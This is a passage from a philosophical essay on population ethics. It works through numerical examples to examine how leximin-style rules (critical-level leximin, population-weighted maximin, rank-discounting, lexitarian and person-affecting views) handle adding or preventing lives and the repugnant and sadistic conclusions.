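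But gains below the threshold still have absolute priority over losses above it. If one person could rise from −1 to −0.9, the rule would let eight billion people fall from 50 to 0, since they would all still have enough. The better-off are now guaranteed a minimum, but they can lose everything above it.

Bossert and colleagues point out that the rules have some support outside philosophy. When there is enough for everyone to reach the threshold and the population is fixed, the rules maximize the sum of welfare, weighted by $g$, subject to a floor. In experiments by Frohlich and Oppenheimer, more people supported maximizing the total with a floor than supported either maximin or utilitarianism. These experiments are weaker evidence about births, where the difficulty is a person whom nobody can lift to the floor.

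A single bad life can still make a future worse than an empty one, depending on $\theta$. With $\theta$ at 0, a future with eight billion people at 50 and one at −1 has a negative $L$, while $L$ is 0 if nobody is born. The empty future is therefore better, as it is under leximin. With $\theta$ at −50 and $\alpha$ at 0, the person at −1 is above the threshold, so $L$ is 0 for both futures and the good lives easily outweigh the bad one in $H$.

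The choice of $\theta$ and $\alpha$ also determines whether a rule avoids the repugnant conclusion and what Arrhenius calls the sadistic conclusion, that adding people with lives below the neutral level can be better than adding people with lives above it. In this table, $g$ again leaves welfare above the threshold unchanged:

| | $\theta=4$, $\alpha=4$ | $\theta=0$, $\alpha=4$ | $\theta=-50$, $\alpha=0$ |
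|---|---|---|---|
| Adding eight billion people at 50 and one at 3 | worse | better | better |
| Adding eight billion people at 50 and one at −1 | worse | worse | better |
| Adding eight billion people at 50 and one at −51 | worse | worse | worse |
| Preventing Ana's life | better | better | worse |
| Avoids the repugnant conclusion | yes | yes | no |
| Avoids the sadistic conclusion | no | yes | yes |

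Bossert and colleagues prove that a rule in this family avoids both conclusions only if $\theta$ is 0 and $\alpha$ is positive. The middle column shows such a rule, under which any life below the neutral level outweighs a whole future of good ones. The rule in the last column seems more plausible to anyone who can accept the repugnant conclusion. It protects Ana, counts adding a life at −49 as bad, and lets only an extremely bad life outweigh the rest of the future.

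Bossert and colleagues prove that if the critical level is the same for every population, we cannot remove even that exception by making it neutral or good to add very badly-off people while still giving them priority once they exist. Suppose the threshold is 4 and the critical level is 0. Adding a person at 2 is then good for the group below the threshold. Because this group has absolute priority, adding the person at 2, inside the group, would be better than adding them at 5, outside it, which violates strong Pareto. The critical level must therefore be at least as high as the threshold.

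It follows that adding one bad life can always outweigh adding any number of good ones. Suppose at least one person is below the threshold whatever we do, and we add another. The new person is also below the critical level, so the group below the threshold becomes worse. Absolute priority then makes the whole outcome worse, however many good lives we add above the threshold. Moving the threshold changes how bad a life must be to have this effect, but doesn't remove the effect. To avoid it while keeping strong Pareto, we have to drop absolute priority or let the critical level depend on who else exists.

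## Leximin rules that take population size into account

Critical-level leximin fills every empty place at the same level, regardless of who else exists. We could instead let that level depend on how many people there are or how well off they are. A short proof shows how much any such rule can achieve.

### A dilemma for every extension of leximin

Take any complete and transitive ranking that agrees with leximin on populations of the same size. Suppose $n$ people are at level 100, and let $a$ and $b$ be levels with $0 < a < b < 100$.

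1. Suppose that adding a person at $a$ doesn't make things worse. Then $(100, \dots, 100, a) \succsim (100, \dots, 100)$.
2. By leximin, $n+1$ people at $b$ are better than $(100, \dots, 100, a)$, because the minimum is $b$ instead of $a$.
3. By transitivity, $n+1$ people at $b$ are better than $n$ people at 100.

When $a$ is 0.1 and $b$ is 0.2, this is the earlier argument from mere addition to the repugnant conclusion, in which $n$ people give up almost everything so that one more person can exist. A ranking that rejects this trade must also reject the supposition in step 1. Since the ranking is complete, it must then rank the world as better without the person at $a$.

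For our three people, either (6, 10) is better than (2, 6, 10), or three people at 2.1 are better than Ben at 6 and Cy at 10.

We face this choice separately at every level, which makes it harder than a conflict only about lives barely worth living. Suppose someone thinks that a billion people at 100 are at least as good as a billion and one people at 20. Under leximin, they must then say that adding a person at 19 to the billion at 100 makes the world worse, even if life at 19 is very good. An incomplete ranking can avoid this by leaving the populations unranked, as the rule with an interval of critical levels does, but a complete ranking can't.

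The argument is a shortened version of Derek Parfit's mere addition paradox. Spears and Budolfson credit Yew-Kwang Ng with proving in 1989 that any plausible ranking must imply the repugnant conclusion, violate mere addition, or violate non-anti-egalitarianism. This last principle says that an equal distribution is better than an unequal one with the same number of people and a lower total. Zuber cites a similar proof by Erik Carlson.

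Those arguments involve far more people, because equalizing has to raise the total. To get from a billion people at 100 to a population with everyone at 1 by adding people at 0.5, we would have to add more than 198 billion of them, whereas with leximin adding one is enough.

### Critical levels that vary

A rule with varying critical levels has to give up existence independence, which forces the same level on every population.

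*How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (Sakamoto 2022) gives a reason to take population size into account that doesn't depend on leximin. If we start with any population, however well off, and add people at the critical level $c$, the result is equally good. Under a mild equality axiom, giving everyone the average is no worse. With enough additions the average falls almost to $c$, so some large population just above $c$ is better than the one we started with. Utilitarians who accept existence independence and a critical level face this result too.

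The 1996 paper that introduced critical-level leximin also contains a second rule, positional-extension leximin. Blackorby and colleagues characterize it with the axiom of positional leximin consistency, which allows critical levels to vary.

Arlegi and colleagues keep the procedure of critical-level leximin but fill the smaller population at a variable level. Their result about intransitivity is easy to illustrate. Suppose we fill each population at its own average, which rises whenever anybody in it becomes better off:

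- (1, 10, 10) is better than (1, 9, 110), because the second-lowest numbers are 10 and 9.
- (1, 9, 110) is better than (1, 8, 8, 8), because its average is 40 and the filled list is (1, 9, 40, 110).
- (1, 8, 8, 8) is better than (1, 10, 10), because the average of the latter is 7 and the filled list is (1, 7, 10, 10).

In the first comparison, leximin ignores the person at 110 because the second position already decides the result. That person still raises the average, which affects the other comparisons. Arlegi and colleagues prove that the problem does not arise under a weak monotonicity condition. Arlegi and Nieto (2012) study the same kind of rule again in *Egalitarianism, Variable Population and Monotonic Critical Level*.

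Sakamoto's own leximin rule fills the smaller population at the level of its best-off member. This avoids the cycle, and it differs from Zuber's tie-breaker for naive leximin only when everyone in the smaller population is below 0. Sakamoto says the rule guarantees that adding a better group to a population is never worse than adding a worse group, but I think this claim is mistaken. On their own, two people at 8 and 9 are better than one person at 8, whose filled list is (8, 8). But if somebody at 10 exists either way, we compare (8, 9, 10) with the filled list (8, 10, 10), so adding only the person at 8 is better.

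Under these rules, removing Ana from (2, 6, 10) is an improvement unless the critical level for the remaining list, (6, 10), is at most 2. Filling that list at the average gives (6, 8, 10), and filling it at the level of the best-off gives (6, 10, 10), both of which are better than (2, 6, 10). But if the critical level is at most 2, the dilemma implies that three people at 2.1 are better than Ben and Cy alone at 6 and 10.

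### Zuber's population weights

Zuber takes a different approach and gives population size a weight of its own. Under population-adjusted maximin, a population of $n$ people gets the score

$$S(x) = \begin{cases} \kappa_n \, x_{(1)} & \text{if } x_{(1)} > 0 \\ x_{(1)} & \text{if } x_{(1)} \leq 0 \end{cases}$$

and the higher score is better. The weights start at $\kappa_1 = 1$ and never fall as the population grows. If they all equal 1, we are back at Bossert's maximin.

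Zuber derives the rule from maximin and two further assumptions. First, every population has some critical level at or above 0, which may vary between populations. Second, multiplying everyone's welfare by the same positive number never changes the ranking, so the choice of unit doesn't matter, although the location of zero does. Suppose one person at 1 is exactly as good as three people at 0.577. By the second assumption, one person at 10 is as good as three people at 5.77, and the same ratio holds at every positive level. A single weight of 1/0.577, or about 1.73, therefore measures the effect of having three people instead of one.

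That is the weight we get if $\kappa_n$ is the square root of $n$. Here are the scores with square-root weights:

| World | Lowest welfare | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone exists, (2, 6, 10) | 2 | 1.73 | 3.46 |
| Without Ana, (6, 10) | 6 | 1.41 | 8.49 |
| Without Ben, (2, 10) | 2 | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| Without Cy, (2, 6) | 2 | 1.41 | 2.83 |

This is better than naive leximin, which counts Ben's absence as an improvement. If the minimum is positive and the weights keep rising with population size, removing anyone except the worst-off makes things worse, because the minimum stays the same and the weight falls. The same is true of removing only one of two people tied for last place. But removing Ana still counts as a large improvement.

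To see when the worst-off person is safe, let $a > 0$ be the lowest welfare among $n$ people and $b$ the second lowest. Without the worst-off person, the score is $\kappa_{n-1} b$ instead of $\kappa_n a$. Removing that person is therefore an improvement exactly when

$$\frac{b}{a} > \frac{\kappa_n}{\kappa_{n-1}}.$$

With three people and square-root weights, the ratio on the right is about 1.22. Ben's welfare of 6 is three times Ana's, so she is not safe from removal. She would need at least 4.9 to be safe. In a population of eight billion, the ratio is so close to 1 that she would have to be less than a billionth of a unit below Ben.

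We could choose weights that grow faster, for example by doubling with each extra person. The worst-off person would then be safe from removal at any population size, as long as the next-worst-off person had at most twice as much welfare. But $n+7$ people at welfare 1 would also be better than $n$ people at welfare 100, for every $n$, because seven doublings multiply the weight by 128.

### Bounded weights

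Zuber proves that population-adjusted maximin avoids the repugnant conclusion if and only if the weights are bounded, meaning they never exceed some fixed number. Square-root weights are unbounded, so a population at welfare level 0.1 can outrank one at 100 if it is more than a million times as large.

In one of Zuber's bounded families, each new person adds less to the weight than the one before. With a factor of 0.9, the weights are 1, 1 + 0.9, 1 + 0.9 + 0.81, and so on, approaching a limit of 10. The weight for a hundred people is 9.9997. Beyond that point, population size has almost no influence, and the rule is nearly the same as Bossert's maximin.

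Suppose eight billion people could exist, with welfare spread evenly from 10 to 11. With square-root weights, it is best for all of them to exist, since leaving out the bottom half would raise the minimum welfare by only 5% and lower the weight by 29%. With the bounded weights, it is best for only about the 218 best-off people to exist. The bounded weights therefore bring back the full incentive to remove people from the bottom, even though everyone in this example has a good life and nobody gains from the others' absence.

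For any bounded sequence of weights that never falls, the ratio $\kappa_n / \kappa_{n-1}$ approaches 1 as $n$ grows. The ratio also approaches 1 for square-root weights, but with those, many small reductions in the weight eventually add up. With bounded weights, a large population can lose nearly all its members with almost no reduction in its score.

The rule also always avoids the sadistic conclusion. It violates mere addition, as we have seen with Ana, but if somebody in the original population is at or below the neutral level, adding a person with a life worth living never makes things worse, because it leaves the score unchanged. The rule also violates the negative mere addition principle, because adding a second person at −5 does not change a score of −5.

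Zuber also considers weights of the form $n^\theta$, where $\theta = 0$ gives Bossert's maximin, $\theta = 1/2$ gives the square root, and $\theta = 1$ gives a view that Zuber calls "total egalitarian". If some feasible outcome gives everyone a life worth living, raising $\theta$ never reduces the population size that the rule recommends, though sometimes it doesn't increase it. In the earlier example of dividing 100 units, one person at 99 is the best choice even with $\theta = 1$, since two people would each be at 49 and score only 98.

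### When the worst-off person is already dead

In the examples so far, a planner could prevent the worst-off person from existing, but this is unlikely to be possible if the list covers all of history. Suppose a person with lifetime welfare 1 died long ago. With square-root weights, (1, 2, 6, 10) scores 2 and (1, 6, 10) scores 1.73, so the world is now better with Ana in it. The minimum is 1 whether or not Ana exists, and her existence raises the weight.

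Counting the dead person also puts the rule on the other side of the dilemma. If the choice is between adding two people at 100 and adding three people at 1.1, the lists are (1, 100, 100) and (1, 1.1, 1.1, 1.1), which score 1.73 and 2. The rule therefore ranks three people barely better off than the worst-off person in history above two people at 100. This happens whenever the weights keep rising, however slowly, so bounded weights lead to the same result. Zuber's proof that bounded weights avoid the repugnant conclusion covers comparisons between whole populations, and it doesn't rule out a similar trade-off among newcomers when other people exist either way.

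Some past lives were surely below the neutral level. The score then equals the welfare of the worst life ever lived, and population-adjusted maximin is indifferent to every birth that doesn't produce an even worse one. Zuber's leximin version avoids this indifference. It multiplies each positive welfare level by the weight, leaves the others unchanged and then compares position by position. The lowest positive life now has the role that the minimum had before. If that life belongs to someone who has died and the weights keep rising, the rule counts adding any person with a better life as an improvement, and it allows the same extreme trades.

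So whether Ana is safe depends on whether somebody in the distant past had a life worth living but worse than hers. This is another case of the Egyptology objection, and the existence of such a person seems to me a bad reason for protecting Ana.

### Discounting by rank

Leximin leads to the dilemma because no loss to the better-off can outweigh a gain at the bottom. Asheim and Zuber weaken this priority. Their rule, rank-discounted critical-level utilitarianism, is a more general form of the geometric rule that implies the Snobbish Conclusion, again with smaller weights for better-off people:

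$$W(x) = \sum_{r=1}^{n} \beta^r \left[u(x_{(r)}) - u(c)\right]$$

Here $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1, and $u$ is a continuous function that rises with welfare. As $\beta$ approaches 1, the rule approaches critical-level utilitarianism, and as $\beta$ approaches 0, it approaches the version of leximin that Arrhenius suggested, which puts $c$ at the end of the shorter list.

In the simplest case, $c$ is 0 and $u$ leaves welfare unchanged. With $\beta$ at 0.9, we multiply the lowest welfare by 0.9, the second lowest by 0.81 and the third lowest by 0.729. Then (2, 6, 10) scores 13.95 and (3, 3, 3) scores 7.32, so the rule ranks (2, 6, 10) higher. Leximin ranks (3, 3, 3) higher, even though raising the lowest welfare by 1 lowers the other two by 3 and 7.

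The world with Ana also ranks above the world without her, since it scores 13.95 and (6, 10) scores 13.5. At this $\beta$, adding a person to Ben and Cy is an improvement if that person would have more than 1.5. A lower $\beta$ gives the bottom position more influence and makes the rule less favourable to adding people. Once $\beta$ falls below about 0.86, the world without Ana ranks higher.

The rule can also avoid extreme trade-offs between quality of life and population size. With $\beta$ at 0.9, the weights add up to less than 9 for any number of people, so a population with everyone at 0.1 always scores less than 0.9, while one person at 100 scores 90. Similarly, one person at 101 scores 90.9 and two people at 100 score 171, so a tiny gain in quality of life doesn't justify halving the population. Unlike any extension of leximin, the rule both ranks Ben and Cy above three people at 2.1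 and counts adding Ana as an improvement.

It violates mere addition. A newcomer with a low positive welfare level moves everyone above them up one rank, which lowers the weight on their welfare. If enough people are much better off than the newcomer, this reduction is larger than what the newcomer adds.

Asheim and Zuber (2018), in *Rank-discounting as a resolution to a dilemma in population ethics*, place the rule between two extremes that Fleurbaey and Tungodden describe in work on fixed populations. Suppose everyone in a long series of generations has wellbeing 10, and one person alive now could fall to 9 so that everyone later gains a little. Leximin never allows this sacrifice, while prioritarianism allows it whenever there are enough later people, even if each gains only a millionth of a unit. Under rank-discounting with $\beta$ at 0.9, the sacrifice can be worthwhile only if each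 later person gains more than about 0.11.

The rule can avoid both extremes only by violating replication invariance, the principle that two equally good outcomes remain equally good when we replace each person with the same number of copies. This principle is closely related to the step in Zuber's argument for maximin that copies the population, so anyone who doubts that step can adopt a rule that doesn't rely on it.

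However, copying can still reverse the rule's ranking. It ranks (2, 6, 10) above (3, 3, 3), but with fifteen copies of each, it ranks the 45 people at 3 higher. This is because the fifteen people at 2 occupy the first fifteen ranks, which leaves much smaller weights for everyone above them. As the number of copies grows, the ranking comes to agree with the Arrhenius version of leximin, so rank-discounting is moderate in small populations but increasingly extreme in large ones.

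### What a large background population does

A related theorem by Tarsney and Thomas explains why such a rule implies the Snobbish Conclusion. They hold fixed the distribution of welfare among people our choice doesn't affect, and let this background population grow. Eventually the rule ranks any two groups we might add in the same way as critical-level leximin with $c$ at the highest welfare level in the background. The theorem requires the background to include people worse off than everyone in the two groups, people better off than everyone in them, and people between any two different welfare levels within them.

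The background people take up the ranks between the people we are comparing. If a thousand of them rank between Ana and Ben, Ben's weight is at most $\beta^{1000}$ times Ana's, so even a huge gain for Ben counts for almost nothing compared with a small gain for Ana. This produces leximin's priority for the worse off. The critical level is high because adding a person shifts the ranks, which lowers the weight of every background person who is better off than the newcomer.

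The background doesn't have to be very large. With $\beta$ at 0.9:

- One unaffected person at 100 is enough to reverse the verdict on Ana. The score is 79.6 with her and 86.4 without her.
- If 66 people are at 100, adding a person at 99.9 makes the world worse.
- If 86 people are at 100, two further people at 99 are better than one at 98 and one at 1,000.

Tarsney and Thomas estimate that around 100 billion humans have ever lived. When they include other mammals since the extinction of the dinosaurs, their conservative estimate is nearly $10^{18}$ individuals. Some of these will not be better off than a given newcomer, but the number who are better off may still be enormous.

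A defender could set $\beta$ closer to 1, but it would have to be above about 0.99999999993 for the rule to favor adding a person at 99.9 to 100 billion people at 100. At that value, the weights in a population of a few thousand are practically equal, so the rule is nearly utilitarian there and gives the worse-off almost no priority.

The weights could also fall towards a positive number instead of 0. Tarsney and Thomas show that, with a large enough background population, such a rule ranks additions as total utilitarianism does, provided the newcomers are no worse off than the worst-off person in the background. Adding Ana is then an improvement because her life is worth living. But the weights no longer have a finite sum, so enough people at 0.1 can outweigh any population at 100. According to Asheim and Zuber, a key condition for avoiding the repugnant conclusion is that adding people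 at a given level has a bounded total effect. Geometric weights satisfy this condition, but they also bring back the incentive to remove Ana.

We might leave out the people we can't affect, for example by counting only those who could exist in our causal future. Tarsney and Thomas object that this abandons the idea of making the world as a whole better. It can also give people who accept the same theory conflicting aims, because planners at different times would count different populations. And it might not help much, since most of the people and animals who will live in the next century may be background to any one decision, which would hardly change the number at each welfare level.

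### The lexitarian rule

*Lexitarian Population Ethics* (Rusonik, Samuelson and Gilboa, 2026) keeps existence independence and drops the idea that adding people can be bad. An outcome specifies how many people occupy each "position", such as having enough food or having access to education. The planner sorts the positions into classes, from most to least basic, and gives each position a non-negative number. To compare two outcomes, the planner adds up the numbers in the most basic class, and the outcome with the higher sum is better. The planner goes on to the next class only if those sums are equal.

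The lexitarian rule differs from leximin because it allows trade-offs within a class. Rusonik and colleagues object that if the poorest person lives on 400 grams of rice a day, leximin would reject a cut to 390 grams however much food millions of others gained. A lexitarian planner can accept this cut and still refuse to trade anyone's food for other people's trips into space.

They prove that a ranking has this form if and only if it satisfies four axioms. First, it must be complete and transitive. Second, adding the same group to two outcomes must never change how they compare (the union axiom). If each person occupies one position, this amounts to existence independence. Third, the ranking must treat any population as at least as good as none, which they call monotonicity. Fourth, when all the positions involved are comparable, enough repetitions of one improvement must outweigh any fixed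 loss.

The union axiom and monotonicity together settle the question of removal. Let $k$ be any group of people, and let $x$ be everyone else.

1. By monotonicity, $k$ is at least as good as nobody.
2. By the union axiom, we can add $x$ to both sides, so $(x, k) \succsim x$.

Adding a person never makes an outcome worse, so removing someone, such as Ana, never makes it better, whatever her welfare is and whoever else exists. We don't have to choose a critical level to protect her.

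By the same two steps, creating somebody who suffers from birth to death is never bad. Rusonik and colleagues acknowledge that monotonicity is "far from trivial", but they adopt it because they don't want a central planner to decide that certain lives are not worth living. This worry is sensible for people who already exist, but it is a much less convincing reason to be indifferent to whether someone with a terrible life comes into existence. The axiom doesn't leave that question open, since it ranks creating such a person as at least as good as not doing so.

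The drawback is even greater if we insist on leximin. Rusonik and colleagues note that their framework can reproduce leximin with an endless series of classes, one for each welfare level, in which we count how many people reach that level. If we start at a level that everybody reaches, the first count is the total number of people, so the larger population always ranks higher.

Any leximin rule shares this feature if it never counts an addition as bad, because the proof at the start of this section then works at every level. Suppose we add a person at −51 to three people at 100. By assumption, the outcome is no worse. Four people at −50 are better than this outcome by leximin, because the minimum is higher, so they are also better than three people at 100. If there is no limit to how bad a life can be, then by the same reasoning any population is better than any smaller one.

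Lexitarian rules with fewer classes can avoid this, since they can give terrible lives the number 0 and let good lives count for much more. But they allow similar trades between classes. If food is more basic than education, they rank $n+1$ people with enough food and no education above $n$ people who have both.

Rusonik and colleagues say that dropping monotonicity would allow negative numbers, with 0 as the critical level. A miserable life could then count as bad, and preventing it as an improvement. But if such a life had a negative total in the most basic class, adding it would make the world worse no matter how many benefits we also added in the less basic classes.

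## Person-affecting versions of leximin

Removing Ana from (2, 6, 10) raises the minimum but benefits nobody. Most of the repairs so far add something to the comparison, such as an imaginary person at $c$ or a weight for population size, but a person-affecting rule does not. Under this rule, one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for someone. The world with Ana isn't worse for anyone than the world without her, so it isn't a worse outcome.

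### Counting only the people who exist either way

The simplest person-affecting version of leximin ignores everybody who would exist in only one of the two outcomes. Call it the common-members rule. Let $C$ be the set of people who exist in both $x$ and $y$, let $x_C$ and $y_C$ be the lists of their welfare, and let $\succsim_L$ mean "at least as good under ordinary leximin". Then:

$$x \succsim y \iff x_C \succsim_L y_C$$

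When we compare (2, 6, 10) with (6, 10), $C$ contains Ben and Cy, who are equally well off in both, so the two outcomes tie. If Ana is already alive and we count welfare over whole lives, $C$ includes her too, and killing her makes the outcome worse because it lowers her lifetime welfare from 2 to 1.5.

The common-members rule also avoids some of the worst results of critical-level leximin, because it doesn't weigh imaginary people against real ones. Under this rule, lowering Ana, Ben and Cy to 0.1 so that a fourth person can live at 0.1 makes things worse, since all three lose. Killing them to make room for a newcomer also makes things worse. The parent who can either help a disabled child or have a second child should help the disabled child, who would be at 5 with help and at 0 without it.

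The idea comes from a debate about utilitarianism. Narveson (1967), in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, denied that classical utilitarians have a duty to produce children whenever the children would be happy. He argued that calculations of utility presuppose that the people in question exist, so a possible child's happiness is no reason by itself to create the child. In *The Value of a Person* (Broome and Morton 1994), Broome sets out two of Narveson's arguments. One is that an outcome is better only if it is better for someone, and existing isn't better for a person than never existing. The other is that we owe our duties to individuals, and if we fail to create someone, we have failed nobody.

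Blackorby and colleagues agree that someone who never exists can't gain or lose, but they don't endorse a person-affecting rule. They use this point to argue against the principle that adding a person with a life worth living always makes things better, because that principle seems to assume that people who don't exist have interests. The rules they defend are all anonymous and therefore impersonal, as is critical-level leximin.

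### The circle

The common-members rule isn't transitive. Suppose three worlds differ only in that Ana doesn't exist in the first, is at 2 in the second, and is at 3 in the third. Under the rule, the first world ties with each of the other two, but the third is better than the second.

A more serious problem is that strict rankings can run in a circle. Suppose there are three options for Ann, Bob and Cat:

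| Option | Ann | Bob | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 1 | absent |
| Y | absent | 2 | 1 |
| Z | 4 | absent | 2 |

Y is better than X because Bob, the only person in both, is better off in Y. Likewise, Z is better than Y because Cat is better off in Z, and X is better than Z because Ann is better off in X. Using total or average welfare instead of leximin would produce the same cycle, because each comparison counts only one person.

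We could limit the rule to comparisons in which one population contains everyone in the other, plus some newcomers. Broome calls a principle of this kind the constituency principle and shows that it still produces a circle, even if all the lives are good:

1. Ann is at 1 and Bob at 3.
2. Ann is at 2, and the others don't exist.
3. Ann is at 3 and Cat at 1.
4. Cat is at 2, and the others don't exist.
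5. Cat is at 3 and Bob at 1.
6. Bob is at 2, and the others don't exist.

Each outcome is better than the one before it, and outcome 1 is better than outcome 6. Outcomes 1 and 3 contain the same two welfare levels, so they differ only in who has which level.

The philosopher Larry Temkin takes examples like these to show that "better than" isn't transitive, because different considerations may matter in different comparisons. Broome raises two objections in his work with Morton. First, "better" is the comparative of "good", and comparatives are transitive as a matter of logic. Second, the steps from outcome 1 to outcome 2 and from 2 to 3 depend on the same consideration, Ann's welfare.

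Adam Morton, in the other half of the publication, suggests that creating someone with an excellent life could be neutral because the outcomes with and without that person are incomparable. That would deal with the ties. But suppose we also keep the common-members rule's rankings of three people at 2.1 above (2, 6, 10), and of Ben and Cy alone, at 6 and 10, above three people at 2.1. By transitivity, the world without Ana is then better than (2, 6, 10), so the two are comparable. This is the earlier dilemma for extensions of leximin, which the common-members rule avoids only by giving up transitivity.

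### Choosing among several options

A planner may not need a transitive ranking to make a choice. One suggestion is to choose any option that no other available option beats. None of X, Y and Z meets this condition. In other cases an unbeaten option exists, but it may be the wrong choice.

Suppose the planner could help Ana by raising her from 2 to 2.1, which would lower Ben to 5 and Cy to 9. There are now three options:

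- (2, 6, 10) loses to (2.1, 5, 9), because the worst-off person is better off there.
- (2.1, 5, 9) loses to (6, 10), because Ben and Cy are both better off there.
- (6, 10) ties with (2, 6, 10) and loses to nothing.

The world without Ana is the only unbeaten option. The incentive to prevent her life therefore returns whenever the planner could help her by making someone else worse off. There is some logic to this, since under leximin Ana would be entitled to a sacrifice from Ben and Cy, which they avoid if she never exists. But letting her live at 2 would leave them no worse off, and it is hard to see why the mere possibility of helping her should be a reason against her existing.

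Meacham's *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations* builds this dependence on the available options into a theory, the harm-minimizing view. A person's peak is their highest welfare in any available option. An option harms someone who exists in it by the amount that their welfare there falls below their peak. The view permits any option with the lowest total harm. Because it adds up harms, it isn't a version of leximin.

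With X, Y and Z, each option does 1 unit of harm, so all three are permissible. Meacham's view therefore gives usable guidance where the common-members rule gives none. But it also requires the planner to prevent Ana's life in the example above. There, (6, 10) does no harm, while (2.1, 5, 9) does 2 units and (2, 6, 10) does 0.1 units, because Ana could have been at 2.1.

Meacham regards the dependence on other options as a strength. Consider ten people at welfare level 10, the same ten with ten more at 5, and twenty people at 9. Many people think that adding the ten at 5 is permissible, that twenty at 9 are better than the unequal twenty, and that ten at 10 are at least as good as twenty at 9. If some option must always be permissible, we can keep all three verdicts only if adding a third option can change which of the other two we may choose.

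This is a good argument for allowing some dependence, but Meacham's version is extreme. In an online comment, Meacham considers a choice among three futures, none of which affects existing people. The first contains three new people at welfare levels 1, 2 and 3, the second contains the same people all at 2, and the third contains no new people. Each populated future harms one person by 1 unit, because that person would have been better off in the other. The empty future harms nobody, so it is obligatory, even though everybody in the other two would have a life worth living. The common-members rule is less extreme here, because it rules out (1, 2, 3) but permits both (2, 2, 2) and the empty future.

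### When different people would exist

Many choices affect who will exist as well as how well they will live. Derek Parfit called the resulting difficulty the non-identity problem. In one of his cases, a 14-year-old girl has a child whose life is hard but worth living. If she had waited until she was 21, she would have had a different child with a better start in life. Suppose the first child's welfare would be 5, the second child's would be 10, and the mother's would be 10 either way. The mother is the only person in both outcomes, so the common-members rule ranks the outcomes equally.

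Public policies raise the same problem on a larger scale. A housing policy can affect when people meet and have children, and a child conceived even a month later would be a different person. Two policies may eventually lead to populations with nobody in common. The common-members rule then has no one to compare, even if everyone would be at 90 under one policy and at 5 under the other.

The common-members rule can conflict with ordinary leximin even when the number of people is fixed. *On the social and personal value of existence* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve 2015) describes a choice between two outcomes. In one, Charles is at 60 and Dan at 80. In the other, Charles is at 79, Dan doesn't exist and Edward is at 60. Ordinary leximin ranks (60, 80) above (60, 79). The common-members rule gives the opposite ranking because only Charles exists in both outcomes. Some philosophers accept this because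 they think Charles has a strong claim against being at 60, whereas nobody has a claim against the outcome with Edward.

According to Blackorby and colleagues, anonymity solves the non-identity problem. Having a child with a wellbeing level of 10 is better than having a child with a level of 5, whoever the children are. Rusonik and colleagues also mention the problem when explaining why some theorists prefer an impersonal approach.

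Meacham tries to get the same verdict within a person-affecting theory by matching people across outcomes. We match the people who already exist with themselves, then pair as many of the others as possible, each with at most one partner. If several pairings remain, we use one that gives the option the least harm. The girl's two possible children form a pair, so having a child at 14 does 5 units of harm.

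Leximin's verdict depends heavily on how we match people across worlds. Suppose nobody in (2, 6, 10) or (6, 10) has been born yet. If we pair the people at 6 and 10 in the smaller world with those at 2 and 6 in the larger one, the smaller world is better, as it is under naive leximin. The worlds tie if we instead pair people at equal levels, as we would if we chose the pairing with the least harm.

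Meacham concedes that someone might call the result only "person-affecting-ish", and the complaint has some force. Narveson argued that a child who is never born suffers no loss. If we say that the child born at 14 has lost 5 units because a different child could have been born later, we no longer mean a loss to an actual person.

### Existing people and possible people

The economist Partha Dasgupta separates people who exist from people who might. In *Lives and well-being* (Dasgupta 1988), Dasgupta argues that non-existence isn't a state, and that we shouldn't expect one overall ranking when the size of future generations is subject to choice. Dasgupta developed this into a theory on which each population has its own ranking, with extra weight for its own members. *The Welfare Economics of Population* (Broome 1996) describes the 1994 version, which has two stages:

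1. For each possible population, find the option that gives it the highest total welfare.
2. Let the existing population choose among these options, with a weight of 1 on its own members' welfare and a lower weight, $t$, on everyone else's.

In Broome's example, a couple has one child and could have another. The first child would have a wellbeing of 5 as an only child. If there were two children, they could have 6 and 1, or 4 each. The parents have 4 in every case. At stage one, the equal division beats the unequal one because the children's total is 8 instead of 7. At stage two, the family compares 5 with $4 + 4t$, so it should not have a second child if $t$ is below a quarter.

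We can build a leximin version by using leximin at both stages and ignoring possible people at stage two. Suppose the planner could raise Ana from 2 to 2.1 by lowering Ben from 6 to 5 and Cy from 10 to 9. Stage one selects (2.1, 5, 9) over (2, 6, 10). At stage two, Ben and Cy would have 6 and 10 without Ana but 5 and 9 with her, so they choose not to have her. With Dasgupta's totals, stage one would instead select (2, 6, 10), and Ana's existence would not make Ben or Cy worse off.

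Dasgupta explains the lower weight by saying members of a family have special claims on one another, which potential people lack. Broome objects that this treats a possible child as an outsider whose interests count for less, when the child has no interest in being created. If that is right, only a weight of 0 would capture Narveson's view. But Dasgupta doesn't share that view and thinks creating good lives is good in itself.

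Another difficulty is that a decision can turn a possible person into a future person. *The Morality of Causing People to Exist* describes how this can trap an agent in a loop. If a miserable child is merely possible, the child's interests don't count, so the agent may decide to create the child. But that decision makes the child a future person whose interests do count, so the agent ought to reverse the decision, which makes the child merely possible again. Dasgupta's procedure avoids this particular loop by fixing the population that makes the choice.

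Giving less weight to possible people also tends to favour smaller populations. In *Population, consumption and resources*, Dasgupta (1997) finds that a generation-relative ethics can recommend a considerably smaller population than classical utilitarianism does.

### Miserable lives

Under the common-members rule, adding a billion people at −50 is neutral as long as it affects nobody else. Narveson didn't accept this. He held that a possible child's happiness is no reason to create the child, but the child's misery would be a reason not to. Frick (2014) defends this view, called the procreation asymmetry, in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*.

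We can add it to the common-members rule by giving a complaint to anyone whose life is below 0. If such a person exists in only one outcome, we enter them in the other at 0. Adding someone at −50 to Ben and Cy then makes things worse, because we compare (−50, 6, 10) with (0, 6, 10). We still ignore anyone at or above 0 who exists in only one outcome, so Ana's existence remains neutral.

But one miserable life can now make it worse to create a whole generation than to create no one. Suppose that eight billion people would be born at 50 and one at −1, with no effect on anyone already alive. The eight billion drop out of the comparison, and leximin compares −1 with 0. Having no births is better, just as it is under critical-level leximin with $c$ at 0.

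Meacham's view gives the same answer, since the births cause 1 unit of harm and having no births causes none. The two approaches differ if existing people want children. Suppose everyone alive would be at 20 with the births and at 10 without them. Meacham adds up their losses of 10 each, which outweigh 1 unit of harm to one person. Leximin compares (−1, 20, …, 20) with (0, 10, …, 10) and still ranks having no births higher.

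We might compare the largest losses instead of the lowest levels. The loss of 10 to each existing person would then outweigh the complaint of the person at −1, but not that of even a single person at −11. However, this rule departs from leximin even when the population is fixed. In a choice between (2, 6, 10) and (3, 3, 3), the largest loss is the 7 that Cy would lose under (3, 3, 3), so we would have to choose (2, 6, 10), which leaves Ana at 2.

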